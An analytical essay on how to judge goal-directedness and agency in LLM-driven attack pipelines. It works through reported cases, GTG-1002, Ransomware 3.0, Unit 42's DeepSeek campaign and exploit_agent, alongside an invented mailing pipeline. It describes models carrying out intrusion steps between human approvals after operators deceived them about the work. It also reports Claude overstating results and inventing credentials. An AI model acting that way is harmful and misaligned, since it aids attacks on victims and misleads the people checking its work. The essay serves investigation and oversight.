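# Goal-directedness without agency in automated pipelines and scripted attacks

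## Goals, agency and scripts built around a language model

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system adjusts its choices toward a goal, meaning a state of the world such as a room at 20 degrees or a letter answered. A system has agency when it acts on its own account. Engineers and philosophers have argued over both ideas since at least the 1940s, often using torpedoes, thermostats and mice as examples. A newer example is the automated campaign in which a program calls a language model at each step and people are absent for most of the run. Anyone who investigates such a campaign afterwards faces the awkward question of whether something in it was pursuing a goal or a program was merely running.

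Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from the company's threat intelligence group, made the question more pressing. Google's researchers had found a server hosting a system that they named exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the system could act without a hacker directing each step, though Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google's analysts believe that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. People had plainly been involved beforehand, since the code contained comments in Russian and a configuration file held instructions for whoever was to enter the access keys. Data from the victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A person could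 have entered a list of these targets, or the software could have chosen them as it ran, and the victims alone do not show which.

A year earlier, people had been more closely involved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organizations by a group that the company links to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations. The estimate is based on the tempo and volume of requests, and Anthropic could see only the use of its own model. A separate program between the people and the model tracked the campaign and moved it from phase to phase. Asking whether "it" was pursuing a goal could therefore mean asking about the model, the program, the people, or all of them together.

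### The parts of a pipeline

A language model is a trained network that takes text from a user or a program and returns text. The returned text may be a poem or a command that a computer could run, but the model only produces the text and does not run the command itself. A script is a set of instructions, written in advance, that sets the order of the steps. Scripts are much older than language models, and a script that backs up a computer every midnight does not need one.

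Orchestration logic is the program around a model that keeps the state of the work, calls the model, runs tools and decides when to move on. In the campaign that Anthropic described, it also gathered results across many sessions. The pipeline is the whole automated system, made of orchestration logic, model calls, tools and stored state. The operator is the person or group that sets the pipeline running for a purpose. Some pipelines contain authorization gates, where the pipeline waits for a person's approval. In Anthropic's account, there were several, including one between surveying a target and attacking it.

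OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes in five steps how a model's text turns into an action, using the weather in Paris as an example. The application sends the model a question and a description of the available tools, in this case one that looks up temperatures. The model returns a tool call, which is text that names the tool and the place. The application's own code then looks up the temperature and gets 25 degrees. Next, the application sends the tool description, the original question, the tool call and the result back to the model. The model returns either a sentence for the user or another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

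If the application uses a mail program instead of the weather service, the same exchange sends an email to a stranger. Only the application contacts the mail server, and its developer decided which tools to offer and whether to run each call immediately or hold it for approval. The model can take account of earlier steps because the application supplies the earlier text again. So if a campaign keeps the same aim for a week, the instructions that maintain that aim are probably in stored text or code outside the model, whatever dispositions the model acquired in training.

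### The torpedo and the clock

The idea that machines have purposes was already familiar in 1943, when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that only some machines do. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. He considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems and flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

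Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs, without regard to its inner organization. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and critics later challenged them on it, but their examples are clearer than the definition. People build a clock for a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but it does not move toward a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can just as easily fire it at random. In a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, the purpose is intrinsic to how the machine performs.

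Negative feedback makes the difference, because it lets the remaining distance from the goal control what the machine does next. If the target lies ten degrees to the left of the torpedo's heading, the torpedo turns left, turns less sharply as the gap closes, and holds its course when the gap is gone. If the target moves, the gap opens again and the torpedo turns again. An ordinary clock that is an hour slow stays an hour slow because the correct time has no effect on its gears.

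A machine guided by feedback can still miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues described one that chases a moving light, overshoots, and overcorrects in wider and wider swings until it misses. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum whose hand shakes more as a glass of water nears the mouth. The machine responds to its goal throughout, so an investigator cannot conclude from a campaign's failure that it had no goal. Nor does success show that it had one, since a well-aimed gun can hit its target without using feedback.

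"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is somewhat inconsistent on a point that matters for scripts. It says that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, but its classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. Its example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement once it has begun. A script that someone aims carefully and then leaves alone is much like that strike.

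Rosenblueth and colleagues also rejected the old idea that a purpose is a cause lying in the future, and they saw no conflict between purpose and determinism. The torpedo pursues the ship by following its mechanism at every moment. An investigator who says that "a program was merely running" may therefore be right even if the pipeline was also pursuing a goal.

Having a goal in this sense is far from acting on one's own account. Someone else chose the ship and launched the torpedo, and the torpedo cannot reconsider. A thermostat also meets the 1943 standard, because it responds to the difference between the actual and set temperatures. But *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) excludes it from agency because it cannot adapt when the link between its actions and their results changes. If the heater were miswired so that switching it on cooled the room,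 the thermostat would keep switching it on. The paper places a language model between a thermostat and a human being, because the model adjusts to the text it is given but cannot rethink its whole approach as a person can.

Miehling and colleagues treat agency as autonomy in means, the freedom to work out how to reach a goal that someone else has set. Autonomy in ends, where a system generates its own goals, is a stronger condition, and accounts differ on whether agency requires it. A pipeline could be highly goal-directed without generating any goals of its own.

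### Three accounts of pursuing a goal

Three accounts now compete over what it takes for a system to pursue a goal.

On the behavioural account, pursuing a goal means reaching the same end when conditions change. To test for this, an investigator changes the conditions and observes whether the system adjusts its choices so that it still reaches that end.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes this stance as one level of explanation, used when a system is too complex for a physical account or for the design stance, which predicts what a system will do from what people built or programmed it to do.

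On the mechanistic account, a system is goal-directed only if it has an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause its choices. Evidence of such a state comes from reading a script's code or, as Rajcic and Søgaard explain, from probing a model's internal states.

### One invented pipeline in three versions

A made-up pipeline is easier to reason about than a real campaign, because real campaigns leave partial records and their parts are hard to vary one at a time. The pipeline below and all its figures are invented.

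An operator has 1,000 addresses and wants replies. The pipeline has a language model write a message to each address in turn and counts each reply as a success. Its structure is the same whether the messages are survey invitations or attempts at fraud. A utility function is a numerical score of outcomes that stands for a supposed goal. Here it gives one point for each reply and nothing for silence, so it runs from 0 to 1,000. A system's policy is the rule, possibly with some randomness, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. The example has three versions, each with a different policy.

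In the fixed version, the script determines every step. It takes the addresses in order, calls the model once for each with the same instructions, sends whatever the model returns, waits three days and records whether a reply came. The model writes 1,000 messages but never receives the results. The pipeline counts its successes but doesn't use the count to change what it does, so if the first 200 messages get no reply, the script handles the 201st the same way.

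In the menu version, after the three-day wait, the orchestration logic gives the model the record for that address and has it choose one of four steps: send a reminder, write a different message, wait three more days, or close the address. The program then carries out that step. Replies, or the lack of them, now affect what happens next, within limits the builder set beforehand.

In the open version, the operator gives the model the goal of getting as many replies as possible from the 1,000 addresses, and tools for reading the list, sending mail, checking the inbox and keeping notes. The operator doesn't specify the steps. The model might try two wordings on 50 addresses each and drop the weaker one, or leave half the list for later. The orchestration logic runs the model's tool calls and returns the results.

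| Decision | Fixed version | Menu version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| What counts as success | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Wording of each message | Model | Model | Model |
| Order of the addresses | Script | Script | Model |
| Next step after a silence | Script | Model, from four options | Model |
| When to give up on an address | Script | Model, from four options | Model |

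The operator wants the same thing in every version, and every version can use the same model and end with the same result, such as 60 replies. Any difference in how we judge them must come from how their parts fit together and which decisions depend on the replies.

### The order of the judgement

An investigator starts by recording who or what made each choice in the campaign, and with what information. Without that record, the investigator can easily credit the model with a step that a line of code had determined months earlier.

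The three tests come next, one for each account. They are worth running separately because, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers have "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems". In their experiment, a language model moved through a grid toward a goal square, and they compared its moves with the best available ones and examined its internal activity. An investigator may have only the logs of a finished campaign and be unable to do either. Any missing test should then be noted in the record.

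If the tests point to a goal, the next step is to locate it. The goal may be in the model, in the orchestration logic, in a stored instruction or with the operator, or it may belong only to the pipeline as a whole. This step has to come before any judgment about agency, because that judgment must be about a specific component or the whole pipeline. Miehling and colleagues argue that a whole system can have a kind of agency that emerges from much simpler parts, so judging the model alone would not settle whether the pipeline is an agent.

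Estimating a pipeline's risk requires asking what it would do if someone blocked its usual route. Oversight belongs at the decisions where a person could still change the outcome. Assigning responsibility requires identifying the people behind those decisions, including the operator who chose the goal, the builder who chose the tools and the company that supplied the model.

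## Recording who decided what in an automated campaign

The record of a campaign should be a list of decisions, where a decision is any point at which the run could have gone another way. A decision can come from a person typing in an address, a line of code in a script, or a language model returning the name of one tool rather than another. An investigator can write "the model" beside a decision without claiming that the model has a goal.

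The raw material is whatever survives of the run, such as logs, code, configuration files, stored instructions and messages from the operator. Five questions bring out most of the decisions that matter:

1. Who set the end? In the invented mailing pipeline, the operator did.
2. Who chose the targets? The operator also supplied the addresses, but in the open version the model can leave some of them for later, so part of this decision moves to the model.
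3. Who chose the next step after each result? The fixed, menu and open versions differ most here.
4. Who judged success? A program that counts replies and a person who reads them can reach different verdicts on the same run.
5. Who could have stopped the run? The answer often includes people who never used the power, such as staff at the company that supplies the model.

For each decision, the investigator records who or what made it, what the alternatives were, and what information was available at the time. Each entry should cite its evidence. Code the investigator has read is better evidence than an inference from the timing of requests, and either is better than a company's summary of logs it has not released. If the evidence does not settle an entry, the investigator records it as "unknown".

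Large decisions often need to be recorded as several smaller ones. "The target" may mean an organization, a computer inside it or a single file, and a person may have chosen the organization while the model chose the computer and the file. Approvals also need splitting, because a person who approves an attack has usually read a summary first, and whoever or whatever wrote that summary had some influence on the person's decision.

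### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and described that November. Over ten days of investigation, Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry on the campaign that differs from Anthropic's account on one decision.

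| Decision | Who or what took it |
|---|---|
| What the campaign was for | People |
| Which organizations to target | People |
| How to divide the work into tasks | Claude, according to Anthropic; the operators, according to MITRE |
| Next step within a phase | Claude |
| When to move to the next phase | Orchestration logic, with a person's approval at the main escalations |
| Which systems to examine inside a target | Claude, with a person's approval for the most sensitive |
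| Whether a step had worked | Claude first, then people who checked its claims |
| Which stolen data to take and keep | People, after Claude had sorted it |
| Whether to stop | The operators at each gate; Anthropic, by banning accounts |

People made more of the decisions than the phrase "AI-orchestrated" suggests. They chose the targets and approved the move from survey to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data. Between these decisions, Claude worked largely without guidance. It decided which services to examine, determined which credentials gave access to which systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

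The disputed row, on who divided the attacks into tasks, affects what the model could have known. Anthropic writes that the attackers' framework used Claude to break multi-stage attacks into separate technical tasks, which then went to further instances of Claude, while MITRE writes that the operators broke up the attacks. Anthropic also writes that Claude carried out the tasks without access to the wider malicious context. An instance that received a single task could easily lack that context, but an instance that divided a whole attack must have received some description of the whole, even if it was false (the operators did lie to Claude about who they were and what the work was for). So the entry for what the model knew should probably differ between instances, but Anthropic's account is not detailed enough to fill it in.

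Anthropic gives two examples of how much time Claude and the people each spent. In a break-in, Claude spends one to four hours on five sets of tasks, starting with a survey of the target and ending inside its network. Between the third and fourth sets, a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second example, Claude spends two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what the group will finally take.

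The two approvals gave people different amounts of control. In the break-in, a refusal would have stopped the attack at the testing stage. In the database example, Anthropic lists nine steps for Claude, and the approval comes after the ninth. The sixth step is downloading the complete results to a local system. If the list is chronological and the local system belonged to the attackers, the theft had already happened by the time a person looked, and the approval decided only what happened to the data next.

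Claude also judged its own success, but Anthropic found that it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These errors are also a problem for investigators, because Claude wrote the campaign's documentation, which tracked the credentials, the stolen data and the progress of each attack. Anyone who reconstructs a campaign from such files is relying on the same model that misled the operators, and should check the files against traces on the victims' systems before recording a success.

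### Why a share of effort is not a share of decisions

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the "total effort". Total effort presumably includes work that was not tactical, such as choosing targets and building the framework, so the two estimates may not be shares of the same total, even though they add up to 100 percent. Neither estimate is a count of decisions, so they don't show that people made 10 to 20 percent of the decisions.

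The break-in and the database example show that working time is a poor measure of who decided what. Taking Anthropic's times at their extremes, people supplied between about 1 and 14 percent of the working time in each, but in that time a person decided whether the attack would go ahead. In the break-in, two minutes against four hours gives just under 1 percent, and ten minutes against one hour gives 14 percent.

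Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't help much, because one decision can shape a thousand others. Suppose the builder of the menu version had left "send a reminder" off the menu. That would have changed every choice the model faced, but a tally would show at least 1,000 decisions for the model and one for the builder.

It is more useful to ask what would have happened if each decision had gone the other way. If the operators of GTG-1002 had entered 30 other names, the campaign would have targeted those organizations instead. If Claude had examined groups of servers in a different order, the result would probably have been much the same. Some of Claude's decisions still look important by this measure. When it sorted a stolen database by value, it largely determined what a person with five to twenty minutes would look at.

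### Three more campaigns

In three other cases, the decisions are made in different places. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype they built at New York University, in which a language model directs an extortion attack on a computer. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker. Google reported the third case, exploit_agent, that November.

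| Decision | Ransomware 3.0 | Unit 42's case | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end | The researchers, in stored prompts | The operator | The operator or builder |
| The targets | The attacker picks the machine, the model picks the files | The model, within a first task from the operator | Unknown |
| The next step | The researchers fix the phases, the model picks among three forms of attack | The model | Apparently a repeating program, with models doing the work |
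| Success | The model checks whether its code ran properly | The model | Unknown |
| Stopping | Whoever runs the model that the program calls | The operator, or the company running the model | Unknown |

Raz and colleagues wrote the purpose of the Ransomware 3.0 prototype into ordinary-language prompts stored inside the program. The program sends these prompts to a model stage by stage and runs the code the model returns. The attacker gives up control after launching the program. An investigator who looked only at the running system would find nobody giving orders, because a person had already written them in the prompts.

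Raz and colleagues fixed four phases and their order, and gave the program three things it can do to a victim's files: encrypt, steal or destroy them. So the model has less room to decide than they suggest when they write that they delegate the entire decision-making pipeline to it, and the prototype is close to the menu version of the mailing pipeline. The model checks whether each piece of its code worked and returns corrections if it didn't, but it gets no feedback on the extortion. Raz and colleagues left negotiation and payment out of their study, and nothing in the design they describe registers whether a victim pays.

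In the campaign Unit 42 investigated, the operator sent instructions through Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source orchestration program, which called the Chinese language model DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026. The model began with one software product, found 84 installations and failed to break in. It then returned a short text that rated the product as not worth pursuing, compared ten product families, and selected another with 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese addresses, probed roughly 40, and found three with vulnerable versions. Those attempts also failed, and the recovered data end there.

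Unit 42 could quote DeepSeek's output explaining the switch, which is good evidence that a model picked targets. But the operator also shaped the choice by giving the model a written procedure for searching the internet with his own script. The later search concentrated on China, and an investigator would need the exact wording of the first task to know whether the operator or the model set that limit.

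Unit 42 recovered no input from the operator beyond the first task, but he may have sent some. Unit 42 also reports that Hermes Agent exposed the hacker's whole workspace by starting a file server in response to a Telegram command. Someone was giving it orders at that point, but this doesn't show whether anyone did so on 7 May.

The count of more than 460 targets combines the model's exploitation attempts with the hacker's own. He achieved all the confirmed successes manually, taking data from three organizations and running commands on 11 other systems. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* quotes Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, as saying that "overall, they weren't very successful" and that the same is true of most of the AI attacks his team sees.

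The record for exploit_agent is the least detailed, although the claims about it are the largest. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continuously monitors changes to popular web software, drafts attacks and runs them automatically. It was connected to several language models. If the system repeats the same sequence for every update, a program sets the order of the steps and the models fill in their content. The models would then have less choice over the next step than DeepSeek had in Unit 42's case. Neither Riley nor Otto reports whether the models could depart from the sequence.

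Otto's statement that no human took part at any stage is broader than the words he quotes from Google. Google describes attackers who used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and an intrusion has other stages. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for exploring networks from the inside, and it is not clear who or what ran them. The configuration file contained a note to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", so there was apparently a chat in which a person might have typed instructions.

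### What "autonomous" means in a threat report

A system runs unattended when no person is operating it, as with the midnight backup script and the fixed version of the mailing pipeline. Autonomy in means, as Miehling and colleagues use the term, requires more than that. Threat reports often use "autonomous" for both, and some of the evidence they offer can show only that a system ran unattended.

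At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, and Anthropic concludes that this tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The speed does prove that nobody was typing the requests, but a fixed script that called a model at every step could work just as fast. To find out whether Claude was choosing the next step, an investigator would have to read the requests and replies. Anthropic presumably did so, but it has published only a description of them.

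Instructions that people write before a run are easy to overlook in the same way. CyberInsider, summarizing a Google report, describes attackers who build systems that scan targets autonomously. In one intrusion from the second quarter of 2026, the attacker combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and "predefined agent instructions". Those instructions already contained some of the decisions, however little the attacker did during the run.

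Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes AI's role in them as increasingly autonomous, though people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one Russian espionage operation, AI workflows did much of the work, from development to data theft, and the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' stored instructions. A person who revises instructions between runs can control much of what happens without taking part in any run.

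When a source uses the word "autonomous", an investigator can instead state who was absent, for how long, and what the model chose during that time. For GTG-1002, the investigator would write that Claude chose its own technical steps for hours at a time between approvals. For exploit_agent, the investigator would write that Google believes no person took part between the discovery of a flaw and the attack on it. Nothing published so far shows what the models chose.

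### Doubts about Anthropic's report

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 when it came out, and the report itself gives reasons for doubt. Anthropic does not name the victims or include the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that defenders use to look for the same intruders in their own systems, so the account is hard for anyone outside the company to check.

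The 80 to 90 percent figure is also open to question because Anthropic does not show how it calculated it. If the attackers spent weeks building the framework, or did part of the work with tools other than Claude, Anthropic would have had to guess how much that added to the total effort.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this account, since it ends the report by arguing that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence. I give this interest little weight, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would hardly stress that the model invented results.

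Later cases are better evidence about whether such a campaign is possible than about whether this one went as Anthropic describes. Unit 42's evidence is the most useful, because it comes from a different company, concerns a different model and includes the model's own text. The session of 7 May makes it hard to maintain that a language model cannot choose successive steps in a live campaign. However, every attempt in that session failed, which gives some support to the sceptics' doubts about results.

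Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. This evidence comes from the same company, with the same limited view, so it cannot settle doubts about the earlier report.

Google was slower to describe attacks as fully autonomous. Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, reported in April that Google said fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread. Riley notes that, as late as September, Google had not observed any fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which people approved the main escalations. But none of the later cases confirms the figure of 80 to 90 percent, and confirming it would require Anthropic's logs.

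### Common errors in the record

Investigators often make the mistake of examining only the model. An investigator who looked at a single instance of Claude in GTG-1002 might see only a routine technical request and a competent answer, and miss the espionage. Someone who looked at all of Claude's work, but not at the orchestration logic around it, might conclude that Claude had run the whole campaign. Raz and colleagues designed their prototype to work with any language model, so replacing the model would not change the prototype's phases or purpose.

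An account can just as easily leave out the operator. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a bulletin published by the university's security operations centre four days after Unit 42's report, states that the operator "had sent one instruction over Telegram and walked away". Unit 42 had reported only that it could not recover any further input. The bulletin also describes the AI as "bored with its target", whereas the log contains an estimate that probably none of the 84 installations was exploitable.

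MITRE's entry on GTG-1002, if anything, understates the model's role. Almost every line begins with the adversary using Claude Code to do something, even when describing scanning that, by Anthropic's account, Claude did without human guidance. This convention is reasonable for a catalogue of what attackers do, but an investigator who copied it into a decision table would leave out most of the model's choices.

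Vendors' labels can mislead investigators who treat them as findings. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the exploit_agent findings and promotes its own AI security product on the same page. The label "autonomous" may still be accurate, but it does not identify who chose the French websites, who judged whether an attack had worked or who could have stopped the system. Matthews reports that some AI-generated exploits failed and that Google expects less human involvement to be needed in future, which suggests that some is still needed. Those three entries for exploit_agent should stay "unknown" until Google or someone else publishes more.

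## Testing behaviour: does the system still reach its end when conditions change?

A table of decisions can show that a model chose the next step in a campaign, but not that it chose the step to reach some end. To test for this, an investigator changes the conditions and checks whether the system still reaches the same end. Philosophers and biologists argued over this behavioural test for much of the twentieth century, mostly using rats, pendulums and wasps as examples, and their objections apply to scripts with little change.

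### Plasticity and persistence

*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) describes the behaviour to look for with two ideas, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it tends to reach the same end from many different starting points, an idea Kodaj takes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1947). A system is persistent if it tends to correct its course when something gets in the way, an idea he takes from Ernest Nagel's "Teleology Revisited" (1977).

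Kodaj's example is a rat in a maze with food at the centre. A hungry rat with a good nose reaches the food from any entrance. If one passage is blocked, the rat finds another, and if there is a hurdle in its way, it climbs over. A rat that reached the food from one entrance but scratched its ear at all the others would not be pursuing the food, even if it always succeeded from that one entrance.

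Nagel's notion of plasticity also covered different paths to the same end, as Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel's standard example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

The biologist E. S. Russell had a similar rule for living things, which appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". He added that the activity normally stops at the goal, as a rat stops eating when it is full. An investigator can therefore also check whether a pipeline stops writing to people who have replied, as we would expect if its goal is to get replies.

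Nagel argued against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. If this also applied to programs that people write, the fixed version of the mailing pipeline would count as goal-directed. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex. The body's own program controls the reflex, but, as Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, it lacks persistence. If a doctor holds the shin still, the leg does not kick in some other way.

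Nagel's main complaint was that people cannot see the program when they judge whether an animal is pursuing something, so they must rely on behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this unconvincing because how people detect goal-directedness is a separate question from what makes a process goal-directed. He is right, but the test can still provide evidence. Someone who believes that a goal must be an inner state can still treat persistence under changed conditions as a sign that such a state may be there.

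### The marble in the bowl

The most common objection to behavioural definitions is that they are too broad. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) raised it against the 1943 essay on torpedoes and clocks by Rosenblueth and colleagues. They had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object would therefore be behaving whenever the things around it moved. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in a human one. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism with a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder from Taylor.

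Taylor's doubt about picking out the goal is a problem for anyone investigating a campaign. An investigator who already believes the attackers wanted money will tend to see money as the goal of whatever the pipeline did.

A marble in a bowl strengthens the worry that this test counts too many things as goal-directed. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever someone releases it, and it rolls back if someone pushes it up the side. It seems both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it is pursuing anything. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, the term "goal-directed" would cover "well nigh all processes" and be useless.

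He replied by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not determine the values of the others at that moment. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The two vary together only because an engineer has joined them. The marble's position, by contrast, determines the force pulling it back, given gravity and the slope.

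Bedau considers several versions of this reply and rejects them all. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer returns, so its return depends on how the parts are arranged, just as the engine's steadiness does. Adding complexity doesn't help either, because a steel pendulum above a magnet has two independent forces returning it to rest and is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

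Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour does no one any good. If an animal had a marble and bowl in its body as an organ of balance, the same movements would be part of a goal-directed system. Kodaj objects that people can pursue worthless goals, such as counting the blades of grass in a garden for no reason. Whatever its merits in biology, Bedau's view does not help much with the mailing pipeline, because all three versions are useful to the operator.

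Kodaj suggests a simpler answer to the marble example, which is to put barriers inside the bowl so that it resembles a maze. The marble gets stuck behind the first ledge it cannot roll over, whereas a rat would go round. This test is more useful to an investigator than Nagel's condition because a person can actually carry it out on a system. It also shows how much the result depends on the choice of disturbance, since somebody who only pushed the marble would have called it persistent.

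No system gets past every barrier, and even a rat will starve if it is walled in on all sides. Nagel allowed for this by requiring correction only "within limits". An investigator should therefore report the result together with the disturbances tested, for example "kept reaching the end when its usual server was down" rather than just "persistent".

### The digger wasp

The best-known story about a disturbed routine concerns Sphex, a digger wasp. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, which made the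 check look like a step in a fixed routine rather than a sign of care.

Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story of the Sphex wasp famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that seems intelligent. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced it to its origin and found that the experiments had never supported it that clearly.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He also tried the trick on another colony of the same species, where a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, and her neighbours eventually did the same. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American species about twenty years later. Their wasp gave up the inspection at the fifth attempt on one day, and after seven repetitions on the last day of the experiment. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result,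 although his probable source, a popular biology book from 1931, includes it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

Later biologists also got mixed results. Walter Teschner, working with a related species in the 1950s, saw no more than three or four repetitions. In the largest test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann (1985) moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

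There may also be good reasons for the visit. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow and need to go in before they can pull anything after them. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. An experimenter who calls the visit a pointless check may misunderstand its purpose, and an investigator can make the same mistake about a step that a pipeline keeps repeating.

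Keijzer's correction shows that the number of trials matters. If the Peckhams had moved the grasshopper only once, they would have recorded the wasp's behaviour as rigid, and if Fabre had visited only the second colony, the story of the rigid wasp would not exist. The correction does not show that the wasp plans, since 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps never broke out of the routine.

### Disturbing the mailing pipeline

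The test for a pipeline has three steps: name a candidate end, block the usual route to it, and measure how much success survives.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that whatever always accompanies a goal will pass the same test as the goal, so identifying the goal takes some care. Kodaj gives the example of a rat that always defecates after feeding, and proposes arranging a situation in which the rat still feeds but doesn't defecate. In the mailing pipeline, every reply follows a sent message, so the pipeline might be "trying" to send messages or to get replies. An investigator can find out which by interfering with the replies while leaving the sending alone.

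The conditions must also differ enough to count as separate conditions. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected in 1976 that anyone can make a process look plastic by describing its starting points in finer detail. A rat that reaches the food from only one place also reaches it from that place with one molecule moved, which could be counted as a second starting point. Kodaj replies that the start and the end must be described at the same level of detail. By that standard, the pipeline's 1,000 addresses are, for most purposes, one condition repeated 1,000 times.

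In this invented example, with invented figures, each version of the pipeline records 60 replies from 1,000 addresses when people answer by email. A reply counts as a success once the pipeline records it for the operator. In a second run, with 1,000 similar addresses, most people begin to answer through a web form. Their answers stay on the form's website, which the pipeline does not check, and the inbox receives only an automatic notice that an answer is waiting.

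| Result | Fixed version | Menu version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies recorded when people use email | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Replies recorded when most use the form | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| Success that survives | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Lost replies won back by adjusting | 0 of 54 | 12 of 54 (22%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |

In the fixed version, the script records the six people who still use email and does nothing about the rest. In the menu version, the orchestration logic passes the model only the fact that no reply has arrived. The model therefore often chooses a reminder or a different message, and 12 people who had used the form answer again by email. In the open version, the model reads the notices in the inbox and asks the people who used the form to email a copy of their answer, which most of them do.

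The last row of the table is the most informative because it uses the fixed version as a baseline for a system that makes no adjustment, and counts only the replies above that baseline. Without it, an investigator could mistake a system that the change doesn't affect for one that persists towards its end. For example, if success meant replies that people had written, whether or not the pipeline recorded them, the fixed version would keep all 60 and seem perfectly persistent, even though the change would not have affected anything the script does.

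On these figures, the open version is pursuing replies, within the range the test covers. The fixed version is not pursuing them, although its operator is. The menu version is harder to judge because it recovers some replies but also sends reminders to people who have already answered, which would count against it under Russell's rule.

### Inability and lack of pursuit

A system may fail to reach an end because it isn't pursuing that end or because it lacks the means. The menu version recovers only 22 percent of the lost replies, but its model never sees the notices and has no option for looking elsewhere. If the operator removed the open version's inbox tool, that version would record no replies, even if its notes were full of plans for getting them. People can also overestimate a system's determination because the system is capable.

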